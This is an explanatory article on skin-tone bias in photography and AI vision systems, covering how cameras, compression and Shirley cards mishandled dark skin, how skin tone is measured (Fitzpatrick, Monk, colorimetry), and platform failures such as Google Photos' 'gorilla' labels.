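# Skin-tone bias in technology platforms and what it teaches about testing AI systems

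## What is skin tone, and how does a picture get it wrong?

Skin-tone bias in technology is the tendency of cameras, photo apps, face recognition systems and AI image generators to handle darker skin worse than lighter skin. These products have failed to detect dark-skinned faces, put wrong or insulting labels on them, lightened them, and left dark-skinned people out of the pictures they generate. The problem is older than AI. Colour film and the laboratories that printed it already had a version of this bias by the 1950s. It has more than one cause, because the colour of a face in a picture depends on many steps, and nearly every one can work less well for darker skin.

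### Skin tone, race and colourism

Skin tone is the visible colour of a person's skin. Race and ethnicity are social categories based on ancestry, culture and self-description as well as looks, and each category includes a wide range of skin tones. Skin tone also varies across one person's body. In *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)*, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the light that skin reflects at each wavelength, at several places on the bodies of 2,113 people in eight countries, and collected 15,256 records. They converted the readings to CIELAB, a colour space in which L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red and b* runs from blue to yellow. Equal distances in this space correspond to roughly equal visible differences in colour. The researchers discarded a participant's data if readings from different places were more than 15 units apart, a limit that still allows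 easily visible differences on one body. The archive includes no Africans living in Africa and nobody of mixed ethnicity.

Colourism is worse treatment of darker-skinned people, including within one racial or ethnic group. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) cites social research in which darker-skinned people fare worse in the labour market and in criminal justice, even after the researchers allow for family background and formal racial category. Among siblings, darker skin also goes with poorer educational and marital outcomes, especially for women. The sibling comparisons are particularly strong evidence because siblings share ancestry and usually a household.

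A test that compares only Black and white people as groups can miss skin-tone bias. A system may make equally many mistakes on both groups, while most of its mistakes on Black people involve those with the darkest skin.

### From light to screen

When light enters the skin of a face being photographed, two pigments absorb part of it: melanin in the outer layer and haemoglobin in the blood. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that the granules that hold melanin fill about 1% of the outer layer in very fair skin and 43% in very dark skin. By the review's formula, absorption of red light is about 0.7 per millimetre in the fair skin and 8.2 in the dark skin. The formula also shows that melanin absorbs blue light at 450 nanometres about three and a half times as strongly as red light at 660, which is why heavily pigmented skin looks brown and not grey.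 Clinical measurements cited in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* confirm that skin with more melanin reflects less visible light.

Under the same lamp, a dark face reflects less light to the camera than a pale one. This becomes a problem only when the film or sensor has too little dynamic range, which is the span from the darkest to the brightest tone it can record in one picture. According to *Shirley Cards*, a radio documentary by 99% Invisible, consumer film had a narrow range, and digital cameras do much better with dark shades. Some difficulty remains, however. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in a 2022 report that dark skin has "more challenging dynamic range capture requirements" (quoted in Wu, Albiero and colleagues, *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, 2022).

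Exposure, the amount of light the camera lets in, determines where in that range a face falls. Automatic metering commonly aims for medium brightness across the scene as a whole, so the face of a person standing in front of a bright window is underexposed. A light face comes out dim, while a dark face may fall below the level at which the sensor can distinguish tones. Using one fixed setting for everyone has much the same effect. Ibarionex Perello, a photographer who spoke to 99% Invisible about his school picture days in 1970s Los Angeles, remembers how badly the darker-skinned children came out, and supposes that the photographer took one meter reading and used it all day. Brightening the picture later is a poor remedy because contours lost to bad exposure can stay lost, as *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) explains.

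Wu and colleagues measured facial brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, in 127,319 photographs taken under controlled conditions like those for a police or passport photo. The average was 139 for African-American men and 144 for African-American women, compared with 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. Part of that gap is a real difference in skin tone. The researchers call an image "under-exposed" if its face is among the darkest 15% of the whole collection, so the label could also apply to a correctly exposed picture of a very dark face. More usefully, they point out that a face loses distinguishing detail when the image is either too dark or too bright.

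Overexposure can make darker skin look too light in a photograph. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) examined 150 photographs of one African-American subject. Automated ratings put most of the originals in types I to III, the light end of a six-type scale, because overexposure had left highlights across the forehead, nose and cheeks. After colour correction, most ratings fell between III and V. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) found that underexposure harmed face matching about equally for lighter and darker skin, but overexposure harmed it more for darker skin. Adding more light is therefore not always safe. The cinematographer Ava Berkofsky makes the same complaint to 99% Invisible about 1990s television comedies with Black casts, whose makers flooded the set with light and washed everyone out.

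The camera next adjusts the white balance, rescaling red, green and blue so that a white shirt looks white under a yellow bulb or in blue shade. Many methods are based on the assumption that the colours of a scene average out to grey. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a face fills the frame. The correction can then remove the warmth from brown skin as if it were a tint from the lighting. The study instead leaves the face out of the calculation and treats the brightest part of the background as white. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) describes wrongly balanced pictures as extremely difficult to repair afterwards, because the camera goes on to alter the colours in nonlinear ways.

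Those further alterations (lifting shadows, adding contrast, smoothing noise) differ from maker to maker. Cho, Pochon and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable Face Contrast Modeling for Smartphone Portrait Rendering* that the same portrait can look noticeably different from one smartphone to another. In *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025), researchers photographed the same 965 Korean faces with three devices. Average lightness (L*) was 53.2 on a tablet, 60.6 on a smartphone and 64.9 on a professional-style camera. Before calibration, the phone's colours differed from the camera's by an average of 10.6 units and the tablet's by 13.3, well above the clinical tolerance of 2.

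The brightness of a pixel is roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects, so software cannot determine the "real" colour of skin from brightness alone. Dark skin in good light and light skin in shadow can produce the same pixel, and software tends to interpret it as light skin in shadow. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) tested how this ambiguity affects avatars. They extracted a skin colour from each of 827 portraits in four ways, applied it to a digital face in two ways and rendered the result under three kinds of lighting, producing 19,848 images. Colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin.

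The photograph is then compressed to make the file smaller. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, stores brightness in more detail than colour, and by default it gives each two-by-two block of pixels a single colour. In *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022) compressed face photographs to different degrees and tested how well a matching model could tell whether pairs showed the same person. At the harshest setting, accuracy on the second-darkest of six skin types fell from 94.9% to 60.3%, not far above guessing, while accuracy on the lightest type fell from 92.9% to 72.4%. Keeping full colour detail reduced false matches for every group. The researchers saw no noticeable effect at high quality, so ordinary photo sharing probably doesn't cause this problem.

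Newer compression methods use neural networks, which can change the skin tone in a picture. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models in *Gone With the Bits*. As they reduced the file size towards extremely low levels, African faces became lighter, and other groups' faces changed less. Two standard measures of image quality did not reveal this difference because they average errors over all the pixels, and their scores were nearly identical across racial groups. The effect was severe in models built on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, and absent in one model with a different design. A racially balanced training set helped only in some cases.

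The last step is the display. Dark skin tones sit mostly in the low range of sRGB, the standard colour encoding for screens. Schneider and colleagues warn that software which darkens a skin texture by multiplication also shrinks the differences within it, so fine detail fades. A glossy screen in daylight hides more detail, because reflections add the same amount of light to every pixel and obscure the darkest tones first.

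### Shirley cards

For most of the twentieth century the display was a paper print, and the colours of a print from a colour negative depend on how the printing machine is adjusted. KALW's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, includes the recollections of Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division. After the US government moved to break up Kodak's monopoly in 1954, the company built a small printer for independent laboratories and sent each of them a kit containing a finished colour print and negatives of the same picture. Technicians printed the negative, compared the result with Kodak's print and adjusted the machine until the two matched. The picture showed a studio model, Shirley Page. For years the models who followed her on the cards were all white, and many of the cards carried the word "normal". According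 to Wessling's *The “Shirley Card” Legacy*, the flaw was that once the machine reproduced Shirley properly, technicians printed customers' negatives on the same setting, whoever was in them.

Lorna Roth, a media scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, made the cards famous with *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009). She argued that the bias lay in the film emulsion as well as in the printing. Her best evidence comes from group photographs. A photographer could light one dark-skinned child well. But in 1950s school pictures of Black and white children together, the white faces kept their detail while the darker ones lost everything except the eyes and teeth, according to Roth's article as quoted in Lily Cho's *Darkroom Material*.

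Parents complained, but complaints from other customers seem to have had more influence. In a later essay, *A Matter of Skin* (Revista ZUM, 2016), Roth writes that Kodak executives told her that a chocolate company and furniture makers complained in the mid-1960s and 1970s that their advertisements did not show the difference between dark and milk chocolate or between wood grains, and that Kodak then widened the range of browns in its film. By the 1990s Kodak was promoting a consumer film, Gold Max, as able "to photograph the details of a dark horse in low light", which Roth suspects was a coded reference to dark skin. In 1996 and 1997 the company produced cards with an African, an Asian and a Caucasian woman, though Roth notes that all three have rather pale complexions. Digital photography soon made the cards obsolete.

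The cards survive and show who posed for them, but much of the rest of this account comes from memory. DeMoulin places the first card in the mid-1950s and Roth in the 1940s, with an office worker or an employee's wife as the likely model. The chocolate and furniture story comes from executives looking back over decades, and Roth's essay names neither company and cites no internal record. But Earl Kage, who managed Kodak's research studios, told her that it was "never Black flesh that was addressed as a serious problem".

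Other veterans remember it differently. Jim Lyon told NPR that he brought Black models into Kodak's tests in the 1970s. In *White skin bias in old stock film*, a thread on a photography forum, a contributor who says he worked in Kodak research recalls test pictures with up to three skin types. Others in the thread blame careless exposure, or printing paper that could not hold all the tones on the negative. Former Kodak employees in a second thread (Brown, in *Kodak's Shirley*) also remember models with a range of complexions. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can test film on several skin types in its laboratory and still ship a card that shows only one. The light-skinned printing standard is well established, but it is less certain how far the emulsion itself was at fault and whether chocolate prompted the change.

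### Recognising people and producing pictures of them

Film and printing only reproduced people's appearance. AI systems do two further things with skin tone, which need different tests. A recognition system is used to determine things about pictures, such as whether one contains a face, whether two show the same man, or what shade someone's skin is. There is usually a right answer, so a tester can count the system's mistakes and compare them between groups.

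An image generator makes a new picture from a text prompt. If the prompt is "a doctor", there is no real person whose skin tone the picture could get wrong, so a single light-skinned doctor is not an error. A tester can find bias only by comparing a large set of pictures with a reference distribution, the mix of skin tones the tester has chosen as a reference. An image editor is easier to judge because it changes an existing photograph, and the original shows what the skin tone should have been.

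The two tasks can also affect each other. Schneider and colleagues' avatar software first reads a person's skin colour and then reproduces it, so a misreading gives the avatar the wrong skin colour. Maurya and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to score the skin tones in pictures made by image generators. Errors in those scores would distort the assessment of the generators.

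### Three kinds of harm

Researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a product works worse for one group. A 2009 Hewlett-Packard webcam, one of Roth's examples, was supposed to follow the user's face around the frame but did not respond to people with darker skin.

A representational harm is a portrayal that demeans people or erases them. In 2015 Google apologised after its photo app labelled dark-skinned people as "gorillas". The label harmed people by insulting them, although nobody lost a job or a service through the label itself.

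An allocative harm is the wrongful denial of an opportunity or a liberty, as when police arrest the wrong person because of a mistaken face match. It can happen even when the picture is good. Lily Cho recounts how South Africa's apartheid government used a Polaroid camera, the ID-2, to take photographs for the passbooks that restricted Black people's movements. The camera gave an extra burst of light to bring out the features of dark faces. Polaroid withdrew from the country in 1977, after protests by its workers.

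## How is skin tone measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

To find out whether a product works worse on darker skin, testers first have to record how dark each person's skin is. They may ask people how their skin reacts to the sun, compare the skin with a chart of shades, or compute a number from its colour. These methods can give quite different results. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2025) assessed 789 adults in San Francisco, most of them intensive-care patients. The share classed as having "dark" skin was 14% by instrument readings, 16% by the Monk Skin Tone scale, and 26% by a colour chart derived from the Fitzpatrick scale.

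It also matters whether a tester measures actual or apparent skin tone. A person's actual skin tone is what an observer would see under standard light. Their apparent skin tone is the colour of their skin in a particular picture, after the lighting, the camera and its software have altered it. A face recognition system receives only the apparent tone, but people usually want to know how well the system works for those whose actual skin tone is dark.

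### The Fitzpatrick scale

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin diseases. Skin that burns easily needs a lower dose, so the scale sorts patients by what they report about burning and tanning. People of type I always burn and never tan, while people of type VI never burn. The first version had four types, all for white skin. Fitzpatrick added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin in the 1980s.

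Computer vision researchers began to use the Fitzpatrick scale to classify skin colour in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested software that classifies faces by gender. Studies of face recognition and of pedestrian detection for self-driving cars followed, and emoji skin colours are also based on Fitzpatrick's types. In the vision studies, raters chose a type from photographs, without asking the people pictured about sunburn. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, object that such ratings are not Fitzpatrick types, because the raters' judgments replace the questions that define the scale. Vemury, a co-author at the US Department of Homeland Security, made the same objection in slides for a Food and Drug Administration meeting.

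Even the proper questionnaire predicts skin colour poorly. Howard's team gave it to 345 people at a test facility in Maryland and measured the skin on each person's cheekbones with a calibrated colour meter. Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness. Whether a person identified as Black or white explained 72%, and the two factors together explained 77%. Most of the link between type and lightness arose because Black participants most often chose type VI and white participants type III. Within each racial group, the correlation between type and lightness was only 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

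Race is not a good substitute for measuring skin tone, though. Howard's sample contained only two groups, which probably made race look more informative than it usually is. In Lipnick and colleagues' more mixed sample, skin-tone readings for people who identified as Black ranged from very dark to fairly light, and readings for white participants overlapped with more than half of that range.

### The Monk scale

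The Monk scale has ten shades, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, developed it with Google, which began using it publicly in 2022. It covers the range of skin tones across North and South America with few enough shades that raters can choose consistently. The older von Luschan chart has 36 shades, and Lipnick's team found ten that were indistinguishable by eye from a neighbouring shade. Monk's scale comes as shaded spheres for people who rate pictures and as flat swatches for researchers who need exact colour values.

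Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, compared how well different scales represent people. Respondents, especially those from historically marginalised groups, found the Fitzpatrick scale less representative than Monk's. The study was not an independent test of Monk's scale, because Monk was an author and several of the others worked at Google.

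In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) reported more mixed results. They asked 1,747 volunteers to rate their own skin on the Monk scale and on a new ten-shade scale that the team had built from 2,517 instrument readings. Against a grey background, every racial group preferred the new scale. Against a white background, Asian, Hispanic and white volunteers preferred Monk's, and only Black volunteers still preferred the new one. Because people's preferences can change with the background colour, they are weak evidence that either scale represents people better.

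Cook and colleagues' more serious criticism is of the shades themselves. They note that no public account explains how Monk chose his ten colours. By their published colour codes, the five lightest have an L* of roughly 78 to 94, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white. The volunteers' skin ranged from about 30 to 70, so nobody in the study was as pale as any of those five. Shade 6 drops to about 55, and much ordinary light skin falls in the gap between shades 5 and 6. The Monk shades matched darker skin better, and Black volunteers chose shades closer to their measured colour than other groups did. The comparison favoured the new scale, because the team had built it from readings taken in its own laboratory.

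Lipnick and colleagues preferred the Monk scale to the other two charts they tried because it spans the widest range from light to dark. They also found that its shades are closer together at the ends. Neighbouring shades differ by 11.3 CIELAB units on average, but shades 1 and 2 differ by only 3.0, and shades 9 and 10 by 6.8.

Printing and screens add errors. Lipnick's team ordered its Monk charts from a professional photo printing service and lists the unvalidated printing as a limitation. A chart that prints slightly too dark will make everyone's skin seem to match a lighter shade. On Cook's tablets, changing the background from grey to white led volunteers to choose a Monk shade 0.7 of a step lighter.

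### Measuring colour directly

A colorimeter or spectrophotometer makes the chart unnecessary. The user presses the device against the skin, which shuts out the light of the room, and the device shines its own light on a patch a few millimetres wide and records what comes back. Software converts the reading to CIELAB. The difference between two colours is then the straight-line distance between them:

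ΔE = √((L₁* − L₂*)² + (a₁* − a₂*)² + (b₁* − b₂*)²)

In Lipnick's study, repeated spectrophotometer readings of the same forehead differed from their middle value by an average of 0.6 units. Cook's team found that the left and right sides of one face differed by about 3.5 units, so no rater could reasonably be expected to judge skin tone more precisely than that.

Researchers often reduce the colour to one number, the individual typology angle:

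ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

On a graph with b* along the bottom and L* up the side, the individual typology angle is the angle of a line from the point where b* is 0 and L* is 50 to the colour of the skin. Lighter skin has a higher angle, and skin with an L* below 50 has a negative one. The table below shows the usual six bands beside the eight that Lipnick's team proposes.

| Angle | Usual band | Band proposed by Lipnick and colleagues |
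|---|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light | Very light |
| 41° to 55° | Light | Light |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate | Intermediate light |
| 10° to 28° | Tan | Tan |
| −10° to 10° | Brown | Brown |
| −30° to −10° | Brown | Intermediate dark |
| −50° to −30° | Dark | Dark |
| Below −50° | Dark | Very dark |

A face with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has a fraction of 15/15, or 1, and an angle of 45°, which is light. If another photograph of the same face comes out darker, with an L* of 55, the fraction is 5/15 and the angle is about 18°, which is tan. Exposure alone has moved the person two bands. (A darker exposure would also lower b*, but even at a b* of 12 the angle is 23°, still tan.) In the Korean comparison of devices, the tablet and the professional-style camera differed by even more than this ten-unit change on the same faces.

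The researchers who set the usual bands worked mostly with light-skinned volunteers and measured sun-protected skin on their backs. They put everyone below −30° into a single "dark" band. In Lipnick and colleagues' sample, nearly half the people in that band were below −50°, and the lowest reading was −76°. A company could fill its "dark" group with people just below −30° and appear to have tested the full range of dark skin without including the darkest. The additional bands are meant to prevent this.

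An instrument reading still depends on where and how somebody takes it. Forehead readings classed 13.6% of Lipnick's participants as dark, while readings from the inner upper arm, which gets less sun, classed 5.1% as dark. Some returning participants, mostly people with darker skin, had very different angles on different days although their Monk ratings had stayed the same. The team traced the problem to a wrongly set switch on the spectrophotometer, discarded the affected readings and called people back. The Monk ratings were rougher, but they were a useful check because people made them without the instrument.

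Much of the world has few instrument readings of skin colour. The International Skin Spectra Archive, for example, has none from Africans living in Africa. In October 2026, the University of Leeds' *Making skin colour research more inclusive* reported that Kaida Xiao, a colour scientist who worked on the archive, and his colleagues were collecting measurements in Tanzania to cover more of the variation in darker skin.

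### From red to yellow

Most of these scales run only from light to dark. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, argue that this misses a second way in which skin colour varies, its hue from red to yellow. With age, for instance, Asian skin tends to become darker and yellower, while Caucasian skin becomes darker and redder. They measure this with the hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

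One method measures skin color by hue and lightness separately. Skin hue mostly falls between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow), and the method counts anything above 55° as yellow. It uses L* alone for lightness, with 60 as the border between light and dark, because the typology angle also depends on b* and so mixes hue into lightness. For example, take two faces with the same L* of 60. The first has an a* and a b* of 15, which gives a typology angle of 34°, or intermediate. The second has an a* of 10 and a b* of 20, which gives 27°, or tan. The second face is yellower but no darker, yet the typology angle puts it in a darker band.

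Thong and colleagues applied the two measures to CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs of celebrities. Light, reddish skin made up 47% of the images and dark, yellowish skin 6%. In a second set of 70,000 faces, the shares were 53% and 5%. Some of this imbalance could come from the cameras, since white balance shifts hue. That is less of a concern in another test, which used 739 studio portraits. In that test, an algorithm that Twitter once used to crop pictures chose between two faces. Its average preference was 61% for lighter over darker skin and 58% for redder over yellower skin.

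They then edited photographs to change only the skin colour, as far as the editing software allowed. When they made the skin redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's face analysis service on unsmiling faces fell from 81% to 70%, because it mistook more of them for smiling faces. A test that compared only light and dark skin would have missed this. The evidence that hue matters is weaker for face matching, because most of the differences were around a percentage point on a test of only 1,000 pairs.

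The commercial systems in that study date from 2023, but researchers have kept working on the measurement. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as a point in all three dimensions of CIELAB. In a project announced in August 2026, the University of Leeds and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder are studying how people perceive undertones and how those judgements relate to instrument readings. Human ratings on a light-to-dark chart will not supply information about undertone. In Cook's study, going from the reddest to the yellowest skin changed a person's Monk rating by little more than one step.

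### When people rate photographs

Researchers cannot measure the skin of the people in most face datasets after the fact. *The CHROMA FIT Dataset* (Pangelinan, Merino and colleagues, 2024) lists seven public face datasets with skin tone labels. In all seven, the labels came from the pictures after collection was complete. Their accuracy therefore depends largely on how well people can judge skin tone from a photograph.

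In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested this with the Monk scale. They took 1,515 photographs, in good and bad light, of 19 people who together covered all ten shades. They photographed each person within four hours so that the person's skin tone would not change. Monk approved a reference shade for each person. Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States then rated some of the pictures. The researchers had considered dermatologists, but in a pilot the dermatologists tended to estimate the tone of skin covered by clothing.

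The Indian and American photographers differed significantly on three of the images. For one man, most of the Indian photographers chose shades 3 to 5, while most of the Americans chose 5 to 7. A larger test with trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana also found systematic differences between countries. But the median of 25 pooled ratings per image came within one shade of Monk's own choice for 18 of the 19 people. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual total of three.

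"Within one shade" is a fairly generous standard because it accepts up to three of the ten shades. The other common measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people in the pictures. It was between 0.86 and 0.94 in every country, but raters can reach such values while often disagreeing about the exact shade if the set runs from very pale to very dark people.

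Pooling ratings cannot remove a bias that nearly all raters share, and Cook and colleagues found one. They showed 1,523 raters photographs of eight people, four Black and four white, whose skin they had measured. At the same measured lightness, raters placed the Black subjects about two shades darker than the white ones, an effect as large as that of a 13 to 18 unit difference in L*. Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all did this, and pooling about 250 varied raters per image did not remove the bias. Schumann's team could not have detected such a bias because it compared its ratings with Monk's judgement rather than an instrument reading. Eight faces are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but its direction fits earlier research in which a face's apparent race changed how light people thought it was.

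In the same experiment, the lightness of a face differed by up to 23 units across the three cameras, but people's ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 5 or 6. Raters evidently look at the rest of the picture and allow for bad exposure.

### When software reads photographs

The simplest software finds the skin in a picture, averages its pixels and reports a colour, without allowing for the lighting. Howard's team did this with photographs of their 345 participants. Nine devices had taken some of the photographs on the day of the test and other devices had taken the rest over the previous years, all in the same building under standard office lighting. On average, the lightness (L*) of one person's face varied by 38 units from picture to picture, while the average difference between the Black and white groups was 13 units. The correlation between lightness in the photographs and the colour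 meter's readings was 0.45.

It rose to 0.92 when conditions were more controlled. An operator photographed everyone with the same webcam against a neutral grey background, and the researchers subtracted the background's lightness from the face's. The background is always the same grey, so any change in its brightness must come from the light or the camera.

Poor readings can also lead a study to the wrong conclusion about race. Howard and colleagues invented face-matching scores for their participants that depended on gender, age and measured lightness but not on race. They then ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to identify which factors affected the scores. With the colour meter's readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. With lightness taken from the uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in 29% of runs and race in nearly all of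 them. Race is correlated with skin tone, so the procedure selected it in place of the lightness information missing from the photographs. A real study that finds an effect of race and none of skin tone may have measured skin tone badly.

Machine learning might do better if a model can learn to allow for lighting as people do. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) assembled 42,313 everyday photographs of 3,564 people from existing public collections, adding African faces in particular to fill the darker shades. One annotator gave each person a Monk shade, which applied to all of that person's photographs. Two others independently rated 1,000 of the people, 100 per shade. The annotators chose exactly the same shade 38.8% of the time and came within one shade 88% of the time, although the intraclass correlation was high, at 0.94.

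The researchers found a flaw in how others had tested such models. If photographs of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, a model can recognise the person and reuse the shade it learned. Tested this way, the researchers' own model, SkinToneNet, had an accuracy of 90.5%, averaged over the shades. Its accuracy was 35.6% on people who were not in the training data. This flaw probably explains why some earlier papers reported accuracies near 99%.

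They therefore made sure that no person appeared in both sets, and compared several models. Each pair of figures below gives the share of exactly correct answers and the share within one shade. FACET is a collection of everyday photographs, assembled for fairness tests.

| Classifier | *Skin Tone in the Wild* | Schumann and colleagues' images | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| stone | 12% / 28% | 14% / 45% | 6% / 22% |
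| VehicleNet | 38% / 75% | 19% / 63% | 22% / 60% |
| LabNet | 36% / 79% | 25% / 63% | 21% / 58% |
| SkinToneNet | 43% / 87% | 40% / 86% | 27% / 70% |
| Random guessing | 10% / 28% | 10% / 28% | 10% / 28% |

The existing tool stone did hardly better than guessing on the new photographs. So did an older classifier with six classes, which was right 19% of the time where guessing gives 17%, and one with eight classes did slightly worse than guessing. LabNet, a network for estimating skin colour, and VehicleNet, originally for the colours of cars, learned something useful from the new data but lost much of it on other collections. (Results on one further collection are best ignored for the weakest models, because the paper gives two of them fewer answers within one shade than exactly right, which is impossible.)

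SkinToneNet is a general image-recognition network that the team trained further on its photographs. Its score of 43% is low, but the human annotators agreed with one another only 38.8% of the time. Nearly all its training labels came from one person, so it has partly learned that person's judgement. With all shades weighted equally, it came within one shade 90% of the time when given the whole picture, compared with 76% when given the skin alone. Matias and colleagues think it uses the surroundings to work out the lighting. It could equally use hair or facial features that are associated with race, and so reproduce the bias that Cook found in people. Their maps of which parts of the picture the model relies on show mostly the face, which fits either explanation. A test on people of different races with the same measured skin tone would help distinguish between these explanations, but their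 labels contain no instrument readings. The model still fails under harsh shadows, strong colour casts and over- or underexposure.

The team used SkinToneNet to survey well-known face datasets, including CelebA and VGGFace2, and found few people with shades 6 to 10 in any of them. Errors of a single shade are unlikely to explain an imbalance that large.

In *TrueSkin* (2025), Haoming Lu tested whether vision-language models can recognise skin tone. His dataset has 7,299 images in six classes: dark, brown, tan, medium, light and pale. Only 1,790 are photographs, and an image generator made the rest. Six annotators judged each image, and Lu kept it only if at least four agreed. He had first tried the Monk and von Luschan scales, but annotators reached agreement on fewer than 30% of the images.

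He asked five openly available models for a single word describing the person's skin tone and mapped the answers to his classes. The best, Janus-Pro, was right 49% of the time, and the others between 40% and 44%. The models tended to call the middle tones lighter than they were and often called brown skin dark. The typology angle, computed from the pixels, was right 25% of the time, not far above the 17% expected from guessing. A small network trained on the dataset was right 74% of the time, and only 2% of its answers were off by more than one class.

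Some of that success came from the way the test was designed. Three quarters of the images came from one generator, and Lu had removed the pictures that people found hard to agree on. On Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of medical photographs, the trained network was exactly right only 31% of the time and within one class 79% of the time, though it still beat an earlier classifier made for that collection. The mapping is also debatable because it turned "Black" into dark and "Caucasian" into light, treating race and skin tone as the same thing. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A current model should be tested in a similar way before it is used to judge skin tone, preferably on real photographs of people whose skin tone has been measured.

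### Which method for which purpose

Weir, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found that medical studies measure skin tone with charts, colour meters and cameras, with no consensus on which to use. But the evidence favours some methods over others, depending on what a tester wants to know.

The Fitzpatrick interview is suitable for its original purpose, estimating how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, but it is a poor choice for sorting faces by colour. If participants can come to a laboratory, as in a trial of a camera or an airport face scanner, a colour meter is the best option. The tester should record L*, a* and b* and where on the body the reading was taken, and add a quick Monk rating to check the instrument.

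For existing photographs of strangers, Monk ratings are usually the best measure available. They need ten or more raters from several regions and a grey background. Raters rarely agree on the exact shade, so the tester also needs to group neighbouring shades. The ratings can separate very light from very dark skin, but they are much less reliable for comparing Black and white people of similar skin tone, because the raters' shared bias could be larger than the real difference. For collections too large to rate by hand, a classifier such as SkinToneNet can estimate the overall mix of shades, once the tester has checked it against human ratings of a sample that covers the whole scale.

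A generated picture has only an apparent skin tone, so a tester can assess it using either raters or pixel colours. The two methods may disagree when a scene has dramatic lighting. For an edited photograph, the tester can compare the L*, a* and b* values of the same patch of skin before and after the edit, without using a skin-tone scale, provided the edit was not supposed to change the lighting.

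Engineers can test a camera by photographing known colours. According to the University of Leeds, Xiao's group uses skin tone colour cards in its work with the phone maker TECNO. The cards give engineers a reference for checking how accurately a phone reproduces different skin colours, including when people with light and dark skin appear side by side in one picture.

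## How have photo and social platforms mishandled pictures of darker-skinned people?

Most known cases of photo and social platforms mishandling pictures of darker-skinned people became public because users posted examples. The companies usually responded by removing a label or a feature. That stops the visible error but doesn't show whether the underlying software has improved.

### Labelling people as animals

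Google Photos sorts a user's pictures by what they show. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports that a couple of months after the app launched in May 2015, a software developer named Jacky Alciné found that it had tagged photographs of a Black friend as "gorilla". The error came from the image classifier, a model that scores how well each of many possible labels fits a picture. PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes* reports that Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, apologised on Twitter and announced that his colleagues had removed the label. The app could then no longer display the label, but the model might still confuse the same pictures.

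Three years later, the "gorilla" label was still missing. A Google spokesperson confirmed in a Wired article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the company blocked the word, along with "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searching the app for "African american" found only a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men of any race.

In 2023 The New York Times tested Google Photos on 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's Photos app did not label primates either. Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals, and Amazon's labels were too general, according to the AI Incident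 Database's *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software*.

Blocking the label barely affects most users, since few people need to search for gorillas, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the classifier has improved. The 2023 results may be out of date, because Google Photos now has a search mode built on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google was adding a way to switch back to the older search.

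Blocking the names of primates doesn't prevent other confusions. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a contributor describes how Apple's app confused a late grandmother from Ghana with a late family dog. One family's photo library can't show how common such errors are.

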